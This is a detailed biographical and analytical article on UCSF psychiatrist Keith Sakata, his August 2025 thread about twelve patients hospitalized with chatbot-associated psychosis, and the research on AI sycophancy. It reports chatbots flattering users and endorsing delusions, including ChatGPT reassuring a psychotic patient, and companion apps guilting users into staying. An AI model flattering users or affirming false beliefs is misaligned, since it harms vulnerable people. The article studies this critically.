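# Keith Sakata: psychiatrist at UCSF and commentator on AI and mental health

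## Medical training, psychiatric practice and advisory work

Keith Sakata is a psychiatrist who trained at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). He became widely known in August 2025, when he posted a thread on X about twelve people who had been hospitalized with psychosis after heavy use of AI chatbots. Journalists have since asked him to comment on AI and mental health. At the time of the thread, he was a resident, meaning a doctor still in supervised specialist training, and was also advising technology companies. Both facts matter when assessing his comments, but much of the press coverage didn't mention that he was a resident.

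### Basic terms

Psychosis is a loss of contact with shared reality. Doctors recognize it by delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) or thinking too disorganized for others to follow. It is a state rather than a single disease, and can occur in schizophrenia, in the manic phase of bipolar disorder, in severe depression, after drug use and in some physical illnesses.

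A delusion is a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence. Many people change their minds when someone shows them they are wrong, but a person with the delusion that his neighbors are spying on him will usually find a way to fit new evidence into the belief.

A large language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text to predict what is likely to come next in a piece of writing. To answer a message, the model takes the whole conversation so far as input, calculates how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, adds one of the likelier ones to the text and repeats the process. Because the input includes the user's earlier messages, a reply that accepts a strange idea becomes more probable after hours of conversation based on that idea.

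After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. This is one source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Awesome Capital's blog post *AI Psychosis* (2025) reproduces a December 2025 article from Medscape, a news service for doctors. The article cites a study in which 11 popular AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. This figure measures a general tendency, not clinical risk, because approving of someone's actions is very different from endorsing a delusion.

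"AI psychosis" is the popular name for psychosis or delusions that appear alongside heavy chatbot use, but it is not a diagnosis. Some psychiatrists at UCSF prefer "AI-associated psychosis" because the popular name implies that the chatbot caused the illness directly, which may not be true. Karthik Sarma, one of them, explained this in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* in the fall of 2026. Heavy chatbot use might be an early symptom. Sarma compares it to a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when manic, though the showers don't cause the mania. Or the chatbot might worsen an episode that was coming anyway, or bring it on sooner. Sakata's own phrase, "A.I.-aided psychosis", leans toward this last reading. He used it in an interview for Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*.

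### Medical school and residency

Sakata earned his medical degree at UCSF. His profile on Doximity, a professional network for American clinicians, lists him in the medical school's class of 2021 and gives the dates of a California medical license as 2022–2024. The end date on a directory profile is not evidence that the license lapsed.

He stayed at UCSF for his specialist training. UCSF's *Current Residents* for 2025–26 lists "Keith Sakata, MD, MS" in the Class of 2026 at level PGY-4 (postgraduate year four), the last year of a psychiatry residency. He was a few weeks into that year when the thread appeared in August 2025.

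Psychiatry residents are working doctors who interview patients, diagnose them, prescribe drugs and help decide whom to admit and whom to send home. A senior physician supervises them and carries the final responsibility. UCSF has 55 psychiatry residents, who spend four years learning the biological, psychological and social sides of the field. They work across San Francisco and the Bay Area, and the department's sites include its own psychiatric hospital, the city's public general hospital and the veterans' hospital.

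Sakata's four-year residency ends in 2026, so he probably began it in the summer of 2022. Roznovsky's *UCSF Adult Psychiatry Residency Training Program matches 16* reports that UCSF chose that year's class of 16 from more than 970 applicants and that they were to begin clinical work in late June. The announcement doesn't name them, and its figures differ slightly from the 2025–26 list. Roznovsky wrote that 31 percent of the new residents had California medical degrees, which is five of the 16, but the later list has six, including Sakata. Either someone miscounted or the class changed, so Sakata's 2022 start is a reasonable inference, not a documented date. No public source accounts for the year between medical school and that likely start, or shows where he earned the MS.

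UCSF's psychiatry department held a commencement on June 18, 2026 for trainees completing their programs, but the text of its web page about the ceremony does not name the graduates. UCSF's *Current Residents* for 2026–27 no longer lists Sakata or anyone else from the Class of 2026. This is consistent with his having finished his residency on schedule, but it shows only that he was no longer a resident. His present post is not on the public record.

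In 2025, Sakata worked both on hospital wards and in an outpatient clinic. The Wall Street Journal reported in December that he had treated 12 hospitalized patients and three outpatients with what it called AI-induced psychosis. (The passage is in Slashdot's *AI Chatbots May Be Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*.) Because the residency year turns over in early summer, the first half of 2025 probably fell in his third year of training. UCSF's records support only a training post, and a resident's patients are usually patients of the hospital or clinic where the resident works, so Slow Boring's mention of "his practice" probably doesn't refer to a private office.

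### "Psychiatrist" and "research psychiatrist"

Most of the press called Sakata a psychiatrist. Strictly, the word means a doctor who has completed a psychiatry residency, and many psychiatrists also pass a certifying exam. In everyday use, it covers any doctor who treats psychiatric patients, including residents. UCSF has used it in both senses. UCSF Magazine introduces Sarma as "a UCSF psychiatrist" but calls him "resident in psychiatry" under his photograph. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes Joseph Pierre and Govind Raghavan as UCSF psychiatrists, and Sarma and Ben Gaeta as psychiatry residents.

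A reader who sees "UCSF psychiatrist Keith Sakata" in a news story can conclude that he is a medical doctor who was treating psychiatric patients at UCSF, but not that he had finished training or was a member of the faculty. The Medscape article was more exact than most, calling him a "PGY-4 psychiatry resident".

"Research psychiatrist" is a stronger label, but less evidence supports it. It comes from *Research Psychiatrist Warns He’s Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*, Harrison Dupré's August 2025 report on the thread for the technology news site Futurism. The Association of Health Care Journalists' glossary entry *AI Psychosis* then repeated the label and cited Futurism for its account, so the two amount to one source.

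UCSF runs a formal research track for psychiatry residents, but Sakata does not seem to have been on it. Roznovsky reported that 19 percent of the incoming Class of 2026, or three people, intended to join. UCSF's list of participants for 2024–25 includes exactly three third-year residents (Jack Berry, Chimno Nnadi and Peter Pellionisz), and Sakata is not on the list. A search for his name in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, also found no papers by him. The search may have missed papers, and residents can do research outside the track, so this does not prove that the label was wrong, but no published research was found to support it.

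The label can also lead readers to credit Sakata with separate work by others at UCSF who study the same problem. Pierre, a professor there, and his colleagues Raghavan, Gaeta and Sarma described the case of a woman who became psychotic while using chatbots intensely. She had no history of psychosis but had several risk factors. Sarma founded UCSF's AI in Mental Health Research Group, which is asking patients for their chatbot logs to compare them with what doctors know about the patients' mental health. The group is also developing a questionnaire to screen for problematic chatbot use.

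Sakata's rank probably matters little for a clinical observation, such as what a patient on the ward believed and how much that patient had been using a chatbot. Residents spend a great deal of time with acutely ill people, often more than the professors above them do. His rank matters more when he generalizes from his patients to chatbot users. Claims about how often chatbots contribute to psychosis, or by what mechanism, need systematic research, and a reader who takes "research psychiatrist" literally may assume that he has done such research.

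### Advisory work with technology companies

Sunflower Sober, an addiction recovery startup, is the only company that coverage of Sakata identifies by name. He did advisory work with the company and drew on it for his ideas about safer product design, according to TBPN Digest's *UCSF psychiatrist Dr. Keith Sakata has seen 12 AI-related hospitalizations* (2025), a summary of his August 13, 2025 interview on the technology talk show TBPN. The summary does not specify his title there, the dates of the work, or whether Sunflower paid him.

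That same month, Slow Boring reported that Sakata also advises on safety benchmarks and "red-teams" language models, which means deliberately looking for inputs that make them behave badly. A psychiatrist who has interviewed many people in the early stages of psychosis can help by writing the kind of message such a person would send, keeping the exchange going for a long time, and judging whether the replies steer the user back toward reality or go along with a false belief. An engineer might test only for obviously alarming statements and miss subtler ones.

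A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method, which developers use to compare models or check whether a new version has improved. The benchmarks Sakata advised on have not been named, but MindBench.ai is an example of what a mental-health benchmark can cover. This public platform, built by the psychiatrist John Torous's team with the National Alliance on Mental Illness, rates AI systems on overly agreeable responses, handling of sensitive topics, privacy practices and general reliability. Sakata has no reported part in it.

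The clients for Sakata's red-teaming have not been named. The Medscape article says he works "with technology companies" to refine and evaluate how language models behave in mental health contexts, but does not identify the companies. It also mentions that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up a Global Physician Network to help test the model's responses in clinically sensitive situations, but it does not connect Sakata with that network. The article ends with "No relevant financial relationships were reported", without making clear whether this refers to Sakata, the other experts or the writer. If it refers to Sakata, the work may have been unpaid, or the editors may not have considered the payments relevant.

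These ties deserve some weight when one reads his comments. On TBPN, Sakata's example of safer design came from a company he was advising. His advice may still be good, but it is not a neutral comparison of products. Because other clients are unnamed, readers cannot tell whether they also make the chatbots he discusses. An adviser has a reason to stay on good terms with clients, but also a reason to emphasize the risks, since public worry about chatbots creates demand for psychiatrists who can test them.

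I<br>

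## The twelve hospital patients of 2025

Sakata has described the twelve patients only as a group, in interviews and in a first-person article for Business Insider. No patient's age, diagnosis or length of stay is public. The only personal detail known about any of them is the subject of one patient's chats.

### Who they were and how they came to hospital

Business Insider reported that most of the patients were men aged 18 to 45, and that many worked in fields like engineering. The Association of Health Care Journalists' glossary, drawing on a Mashable story, describes them as isolated young and middle-aged adults who may have started using chatbots to explore complex problems. Some spent hours a day talking only to chatbots.

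This profile doesn't show that engineers are at special risk, because Sakata has not said how many of his other patients were engineers. Psychotic illness often begins in the late teens or twenties, and San Francisco has many young engineers, who probably use chatbots more than most people. A psychiatric ward there would therefore admit some young engineers with heavy chatbot use even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's mental health.

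The twelve came to hospital with severe psychotic symptoms, and doctors screened them medically before admitting them to inpatient psychiatric care, Slow Boring reported. Medical screening usually means an examination and some laboratory tests, to look for a physical illness that could explain the symptoms or need treatment first. An infection, for example, can cause delirium, a confused state easily mistaken for psychosis. The screening makes it less likely that a physical illness explained any patient's symptoms, but it doesn't mean the twelve were physically well. Slow Boring listed infection and pregnancy among their risk factors, along with mental illness and substance use. No source reports who brought the patients in or whether any of them came willingly.

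In the Business Insider article, Sakata wrote that AI was "not the only thing at play". Some patients had lost a job, had used alcohol or stimulants in recent days, or had a mood disorder. Stress, poor sleep and isolation were also common in the days before they got worse, according to the Medscape article that Awesome Capital reproduces. Several of these factors can contribute to psychosis without a chatbot, and stimulants or lack of sleep can do so within days. Sakata hasn't said how many patients had each one. It would be especially useful to know how many had none, because those cases would be hardest to explain without the chatbot.

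Two articles credit the same passage to different people. Glover's *Is ChatGPT Messing With Your Mind?* quotes it from Business Insider but credits it to Kashmira Gander, and describes Gander as a psychiatrist who has treated 12 people with AI psychosis. The Medscape article credits it to Sakata but cites Futurism as the source. Readers of both could easily conclude, mistakenly, that two psychiatrists had twelve patients each.

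### The chats and the speed of decline

The patients had all had long, absorbing chatbot conversations, exchanging hundreds of messages. One patient's conversation about quantum mechanics "started out normally", Sakata said, but turned into "something almost religious". Business Insider reported that this patient developed delusions of grandeur, which are false beliefs about one's own importance or powers.

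Sakata also gathered information from families, roommates and the clinicians who had treated the patients outside the hospital. Psychiatrists do this routinely, because a person may not give a reliable history during a psychotic episode. This makes his account stronger than one based on the patients' word alone. It isn't clear whether he read the chats, and he has not published any.

In several cases, symptoms seemed to intensify within a few days of sustained chatbot use. The Medscape article contrasts this with a Yale study in which an average of about 22 months passed between the first subtle changes and a full psychotic episode. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 22 months cover the whole build-up, while the few days cover only the final worsening. Some of Sakata's patients may have been changing for months before anyone noticed. Mania and stimulant use can also produce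 psychosis quickly, and both are plausible here because some of the patients had mood disorders and some had taken stimulants.

Sakata has not reported what treatment the twelve patients received, how many recovered, whether any relapsed, or whether they went back to using chatbots. Their outcomes would help clarify the chatbots' role, because a patient whose delusions faded within days of losing access to a chatbot, without medication, would be a very different case from a patient who stayed ill for months.

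### Twelve patients, several wordings

The number of patients has stayed at twelve since Sakata announced it on X, but outlets have described it differently. Mashable reporter Rebecca Ruiz recalled the announcement in an interview with Karen Blum for the Association of Health Care Journalists, and Lifestyle Asia repeated what Sakata had told The Washington Post.

| Account | Sakata's role | Period |
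|---|---|---|
| Business Insider | treated 12 hospitalized patients | "this year" (2025) |
| TBPN Digest, August 2025 | personally treated 12 hospitalized patients | the past year |
| Ruiz of Mashable, to Blum | admitted 12 people | "this year" (2025) |
| The Washington Post, via Lifestyle Asia | admitted a dozen people | 2025 |
| The Wall Street Journal, via Slashdot, December 2025 | treated 12 hospitalized patients and three outpatients | not given |
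| Medscape, via Awesome Capital, December 2025 | treated 12 people | "just a few months" |

"Admitted" and "treated" differ slightly in meaning. Admitting a patient means deciding that the patient needs a hospital bed, which a resident may do in the emergency department before handing the patient over to colleagues on the ward. Treating a patient means taking part in the care that follows. The glossary's wording, that Sakata had "seen" a dozen people become hospitalized, is looser still and could include other doctors' patients. According to the TBPN summary, though, he had personally treated all twelve, and he stressed that the figure covered only his own caseload, not the whole hospital system. The outlets are almost certainly describing the same twelve people.

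The period matters more because it changes the rate. Twelve patients between January and mid-August 2025 is about one every three weeks. Twelve over the previous year is one a month. If "a few months" means four, it is three a month. Sakata has not given admission dates that would show which is right.

The reported number of hospital patients was still twelve in December, four months after the announcement. Futurism also gave twelve in its report on the Wall Street Journal article. Perhaps Sakata spent less time on the wards that autumn, or treated no new cases there, or the Journal reused the August figure and added his three outpatients. The latest total on the public record is fifteen, which includes twelve hospital patients and three outpatients.

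### What one doctor's count can show

A count like this can show that something happens and is worth looking for. Doctors have often spotted new drug side effects by noticing a few similar patients and telling colleagues. If Sakata's description is accurate, at least a dozen people became severely psychotic during or soon after intense chatbot use, and other psychiatrists have good reason to ask their own patients about their chatbot use.

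The twelve cases cannot show how common the problem is without the number of people they came from. Slow Boring reported that the twelve were a relatively small fraction of the patients Sakata treats, but not how many he treats. Even his total caseload would not show the risk to chatbot users in general, because almost none of them see a psychiatrist at UCSF.

To tell whether chatbots contributed, a researcher would also need to compare the patients' chatbot use before they fell ill with that of similar people who stayed well. Sakata has not published such a comparison. More than 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT by November 2025, about a tenth of the world's population, so many people who become psychotic will have used it by coincidence. Hundreds of messages is much heavier use than average, but heavy use may itself be an early symptom, as in Sarma's comparison with showers.

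Sakata was already interested in how chatbots behave with vulnerable people, so he may have asked about chatbots more often than his colleagues did. That would give him a higher count even if their patients were similar. It could also mean that other doctors were missing cases.

A study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, published in October 2026, counted cases more systematically. It began much as Sakata's count did. Clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). To find out how many there were, the researchers searched the notes of mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, as *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical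 Setting* explains. Two people then read the notes and sorted the patients into three groups: those with ordinary chatbot use, such as looking up recipes; those whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse; and those who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

Lee (2026) reported in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* that 28 of 215,712 patients, or 0.013 percent, belonged in the group whose psychosis had worsened. In 18 of the 28, the chatbot had amplified distorted ideas that the patient already had. It had apparently set off symptoms in a previously well person in only three cases. Seventeen of the 28 (61 percent) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with about 18 percent of the 17 patients who used chatbots in ordinary ways. Because that comparison group was so small, the gap could shrink a good deal in a larger study.

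Sakata, a single resident, had twelve cases in a year or less, while the whole Vanderbilt medical center found 28 in more than three years. Vanderbilt's count is probably too low, which would explain part of the difference. Its researchers could find a case only if a clinician had asked about chatbots and written down the answer, and few would have done so in 2023. Sakata may also have used a broader definition, or San Francisco may really have more cases, but there is no way to tell without his criteria. The two figures don't measure the same thing, so the ratio between them is meaningless.

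### A documented case from UCSF

Searches of PubMed and a large preprint server found no paper by Sakata about the twelve patients. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), by four other UCSF doctors, describes in detail the case of a 26-year-old woman called Ms. A. UCSF reported that Pierre had seen "a handful" of such cases. No source indicates whether Ms. A was one of Sakata's twelve.

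Ms. A worked in medicine and understood how language models function but had never used a chatbot. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never had psychosis or mania. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her maternal grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but the authors mention no psychosis in the family.

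She started using ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, after an on-call stretch that left her with what the report calls a "36-hour sleep deficit". Some of her questions were mundane, and others were about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him, pressed it to "unlock" more and told it to use "magical realism energy".

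At first ChatGPT warned that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of his life online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were becoming real. As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganized. Her speech was rapid, her thoughts jumped between subjects, and she believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotic drugs in turn. Her delusions went away completely on the third, cariprazine, which she took along with a sedative for sleep when she needed it. She went home after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, though her doctors had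 not yet ruled out bipolar disorder.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, named it "Alfred" after Batman's butler and used it as a kind of therapist. By then it was running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after her first stay, she slept little while traveling by air and again came to believe that she was in contact with her brother. She also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered on cariprazine.

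The chat logs are the most valuable part of the report because they show who introduced each idea, and when. Ms. A herself brought up the idea of a digital brother. The chatbot first resisted it, then gave her material to build on, and finally reassured her. A summary from memory would probably have lost that order. Pierre and colleagues concluded from the logs that ChatGPT had helped form her delusions, whereas a television plays no active part when a patient believes it is sending secret messages.

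They were much less sure that it had caused her illness. Her second episode arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot, which suggests she might have become psychotic anyway. The relapse also can't be traced to a single cause, because she was off the antipsychotic, back on the stimulant, short of sleep and using ChatGPT heavily at the same time. Akanksha Dadlani, a Stanford psychiatrist who had no part in the report, told Live Science that a retrospective case like this can establish only correlation.

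So even a well-documented case leaves the cause open, but it lets other doctors examine the alternatives. They can see that Ms. A had slept very little and was taking a stimulant, and can decide for themselves how much weight to give the chatbot. For Sakata's twelve patients, they have only a list of risk factors for the whole group and cannot match a factor to a patient or a conversation. Others have since published cases with excerpts from the chats. For example, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties. Sakata could publish similar excerpts for some of his patients, if they agreed and the chats still exist.

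## The August 2025 thread on X

On Monday, August 11, 2025, Sakata began a twelve-post thread on X with the sentence "I've seen 12 people hospitalized after losing touch with reality because of AI." Most of the rest was theory about how the brain keeps its beliefs in line with reality, how that can fail, and why a chatbot might make the failure worse. He wrote very little about the patients. Well into the thread, he added that AI does not cause psychosis.

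### How it came about and spread

The subject was already in the news. In July, *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* (Wilkins, 2025) described alarm in the industry after a prominent OpenAI investor appeared to have a breakdown linked to ChatGPT. Sakata didn't coin the term "AI psychosis", which *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (Hart, 2025) had explained to TIME readers six days before his thread.

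According to Deccan Herald, Sakata was responding to a viral Reddit post about "ChatGPT-induced psychosis", in which a user said the chatbot addressed their partner as a kind of messiah. Harrison Dupré's Futurism report doesn't mention the post, so Sakata may have used it only as an illustration.

The thread spread quickly. Mashable's Rebecca Ruiz told Karen Blum that she saw it on X and asked Sakata for an interview. He appeared on TBPN two days after posting. Within a day of the thread, an incident database run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, had an entry titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025). Its AI-generated summary cites reports by psychiatrists, "notably" Sakata, of "at least 12 hospitalizations and one fatality." Sakata has not reported that any of his patients died, and the death probably comes from other cases in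 the news at the time.

Sakata also promised to explain why AI psychosis was "spreading fast", but nobody had figures that could show this. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told The Washington Post that month that researchers lacked the evidence to understand what was going on. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the article, as *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025). In October, OpenAI estimated that about 560,000 ChatGPT users, or roughly 0.07 percent, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a typical week, according to the Medscape article that Awesome Capital reproduces. The estimate relied on automated detection, not diagnosis, and a single estimate can't show whether cases were increasing.

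### Predicting, checking and updating

Sakata began his argument by writing that the brain guesses what reality will be, checks the guess and then updates its beliefs, and that "psychosis happens when the 'update' step fails". Suppose a man hears footsteps behind him and thinks someone is following him. He turns around, sees a neighbor with groceries and drops the idea. In psychosis, he would still believe he was being followed, and he might think the neighbor was involved.

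Researchers call the general theory predictive processing. It is a serious attempt to explain hallucinations and delusions together, but the evidence is mixed. In some experiments, people who hallucinate are more likely than others to hear a tone that isn't there once they have learned to expect it, as if their expectations were too strong. In other experiments, people with schizophrenia are less easily fooled by visual illusions that depend on expectation, which suggests expectations that are too weak.

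"Failure to update" also leaves out how a delusion begins. In one standard test, a researcher draws colored beads from a hidden jar, and the participant guesses which of two jars they came from. People with delusions tend to decide after fewer beads than other people do. They may therefore form a belief too readily and then hold on to it too firmly.

None of this research was about chatbots, so Sakata's claim that they "slip right into that vulnerability" was a hypothesis. Julia Sheffield, an investigator in the Vanderbilt study, gave Psychiatric News a simpler explanation that fits his. Early psychosis is confusing, she said, and people going through it are "hungry for answers", which a chatbot can provide at any hour.

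### The "hallucinatory mirror"

Sakata then wrote that language models choose each word by looking at the one before it and "lock in whatever you give them". He called the result a "hallucinatory mirror". In his example, the idea "You're chosen" grows with each turn.

Models in fact base each reply on the whole conversation. This supports Sakata's argument, because a chatbot's earlier agreement that the user is special influences its later replies. But "lock in" is too strong, because a chatbot can contradict a user, as ChatGPT at first did with Ms. A, the patient in the UCSF case report.

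Sakata later told Medscape that models give the reply "most statistically likely to keep the conversation going". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's training differently. It lists several things OpenAI rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Answers that users like may well keep them talking, but training a model to give such answers isn't the same as training it to prolong conversations. Sakata's description fits some companion apps better. The Medscape article cites a Harvard Business School working paper which found that many such apps use guilt or neediness when a user tries to leave.

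### The evidence that training rewards agreement

To support his claim about training, Sakata cited research by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that in October 2024 the company had found that people rated an AI higher when it agreed with them, even if they were wrong. He appears to mean *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared in October 2023, a year earlier than he said. It covered five assistants that newer models have since replaced: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

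Sharma and colleagues gave the assistants four kinds of task:

- **Feedback.** The assistants commented on math solutions, arguments and poems. They were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.
- **Challenges.** After the assistant answered a question, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.
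- **Suggested answers.** The user tentatively proposed a wrong answer. This lowered accuracy by up to 27 percent, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.
- **Repeated mistakes.** The user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often went along with the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

To find out why, the researchers examined the human ratings used in training. They took 15,000 pairs of replies for which a person had chosen the better one, and had GPT-4 label how each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though raters also favored truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percent.

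Sakata's summary is therefore right about the direction of the effect but overstates how reliable it was. In the study, people tended to prefer replies that corrected a user's mistake over well-written replies that confirmed it, though they sometimes chose the flattering reply. A small bias can still matter, because training applies it repeatedly. But when the researchers selected replies more strongly for predicted human approval, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

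### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A few months before the thread, on April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained of extreme flattery, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model was "even supporting outright delusions". About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

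OpenAI later explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release had not caught the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead, a decision it later called "the wrong call". On the Sunday night after the release, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

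The episode is better evidence for Sakata's argument than the 2023 study, because it involved the product that many people with delusions were using. But it can't explain his twelve patients, since the update lasted less than a week. The ordinary version of GPT-4o may matter more. In the Vanderbilt study, 24 of the 28 cases came after its release in May 2024, and the researchers noted both this timing and the model's known sycophancy. But ChatGPT was also gaining users quickly in those years, and clinicians were probably becoming more likely to ask about it.

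Sakata ended the thread by writing that technology companies face "a brutal choice" between keeping users happy, even if that means reinforcing false beliefs, and losing them. OpenAI had just faced a similar choice. It replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 the week before the thread, and so many users complained that the new model was cold that the company brought the old one back within a day. But flattery doesn't always please users, who had complained in April about too much agreement.

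Sycophancy has persisted since then. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured it in 13 versions of openly available models from five families, at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, while every version with further training did so at least some of the time. When the user named an alternative, most of the further-trained versions dropped answers they had been confident in as often as answers they had been unsure of.

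This supports Sakata's view that training after the prediction stage makes chatbots give in. It doesn't show that human ratings alone are responsible, because that later training also includes learning from example answers. Giving in on a factual question is also not the same as endorsing a delusion. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five main ways of measuring sycophancy in existing research and noted that this research did not examine how people perceive it. That is a serious gap for Sakata's argument, which depends on how agreement affects the person reading it.

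### Delusions and their times

Sakata wrote that "historically, delusions follow culture". His examples were the CIA watching people in the 1950s, the television sending secret messages in the 1990s, and "ChatGPT chose me" in 2025. The dates are rough, but psychiatrists have long observed that delusions incorporate the technology of their day.

The Vanderbilt records fit this. Researchers linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 patients. Another 28 had delusions about AI, but there was no evidence that they had used it. Some of them may have used a chatbot without telling their clinicians. If most had not used one, AI can enter delusions as television did, simply because it is widely discussed. This complicates counting cases, because a patient who believes that ChatGPT has chosen him may have had the delusion before he used it.

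The point is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the thread, because sycophancy would hardly matter if AI merely provided the theme. Sakata responded in an interview with Slow Boring that a chatbot, unlike a television, is available around the clock and "tells you exactly what you want to hear".

### "Because of AI"

Sakata wrote in the thread that "as far as we know, AI doesn't cause psychosis", and that it "UNMASKS it using whatever story your brain already knows". He said most of the patients had other stressors too. He called AI "the trigger, but not the gun", and said there was no "AI-induced schizophrenia".

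Readers on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, quickly contrasted this with his opening words. In the copy of the discussion on frontpage, one accused him of contradicting himself within a single thread and another called the opening clickbait. Others defended him, with one arguing that being hospitalized because of AI is different from being made psychotic by it, just as a person can overdose on a drug without being addicted.

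That defense works for part of the sentence. A chatbot could turn a manageable illness into an emergency, and it would then be a cause of the hospital stay but not of the illness. But Sakata wrote that people had lost "touch with reality because of AI", and he defined psychosis as a break from shared reality, so the opening literally means that AI caused psychosis.

The later phrases are also inconsistent, because unmasking something reveals what was already there, while triggering it makes something happen that might not have happened otherwise, or at least not then. Sakata also wrote that "we're all vulnerable", because traits such as pattern recognition and intuition lie close to an "evolutionary cliff edge". He gave no evidence for this, and the claim makes his point that the patients had particular risk factors less clear.

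The thread's opening spread more widely than its qualification. Zafar (2025), in *Beware Of AI-Induced Psychosis, Warns Psychiatrist*, explained that the danger was to people already predisposed to psychosis, but the headline presented AI as the cause.

Sakata was more precise in interviews. "A.I. isn't causing psychosis. People come in with vulnerabilities," he told Slow Boring. "But it's accelerating and intensifying the severity." He was claiming that an episode comes sooner and is worse than it would have been without the chatbot. He made much the same point on TBPN, and in December he told The Wall Street Journal that chatbots were "complicit in cycling that delusion", as Slashdot reported.

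### *Folie à deux* and cigarettes

Sakata gave Slow Boring two comparisons. The first was *folie à deux*, a delusion shared by two people. He described it as two people with early delusions reinforcing each other, and said he was seeing something similar with chatbots.

In the textbook form, one person has an established delusion and the other, often an isolated relative, adopts it. Separating them often helps the second person, while the first still needs treatment. Sakata's patients mostly resemble the first person, since by his account they already had vulnerabilities or early delusions that the chatbot went along with. If so, taking the chatbot away might calm them but wouldn't cure them. A patient who got the delusion from the chatbot would be more like the second person and might recover once the conversations stopped.

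The chatbot has no illness to share. Sakata said that after a long enough conversation "it starts to hallucinate, too", but in AI the word refers to fluent false statements, not to hearing voices.

His second comparison was with cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer although many smokers never get it. "A.I. works the same way," he said. "It exploits existing vulnerabilities." This undercuts his claim that AI isn't a cause, because a cause doesn't have to harm everyone exposed to it. Doctors can say that smoking causes lung cancer because large studies followed smokers and nonsmokers for years. Nobody has done an equivalent study of chatbots and psychosis, but the comparison is a reasonable guess about what one might find.

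### Symptom, accelerant or cause

Karthik Sarma's objections in UCSF Magazine apply to Sakata's argument, although Sarma doesn't mention him. Sarma suggests that heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom of psychosis. If so, Sakata could have seen what he described even if the chatbots hadn't contributed to the psychosis.

Sakata has not answered this directly, but some of what he told The Washington Post is relevant. Most of the patients told him about their chats and showed him transcripts, usually on their phones. In the other cases, relatives said that the patient had used AI to develop a deeply held theory before the break with reality. That order of events is what we would expect if Sakata is right, but it doesn't rule out Sarma's explanation, because someone who spends weeks on a grand theory may already be in the early stages of psychosis.

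Sarma's other possibility is that chatbot use makes an inevitable episode worse or brings it on earlier, which is close to "accelerating and intensifying". The two doctors agree on more than the thread's first line suggests. Sarma also thinks it unlikely that a chatbot would trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors, but adds that "we don't know for sure".

Sakata's flatter statements lack that caution. The Medscape article reports no solid evidence that chatbots cause new psychosis, but that reflects how little research there has been. Ms. A had no history of psychosis, and the Vanderbilt researchers found a few patients in whom a chatbot seemed to have set off new symptoms. In the middle of the thread, Sakata used the qualification "as far as we know", which is about as much as anyone can say.

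### The dispute over the name

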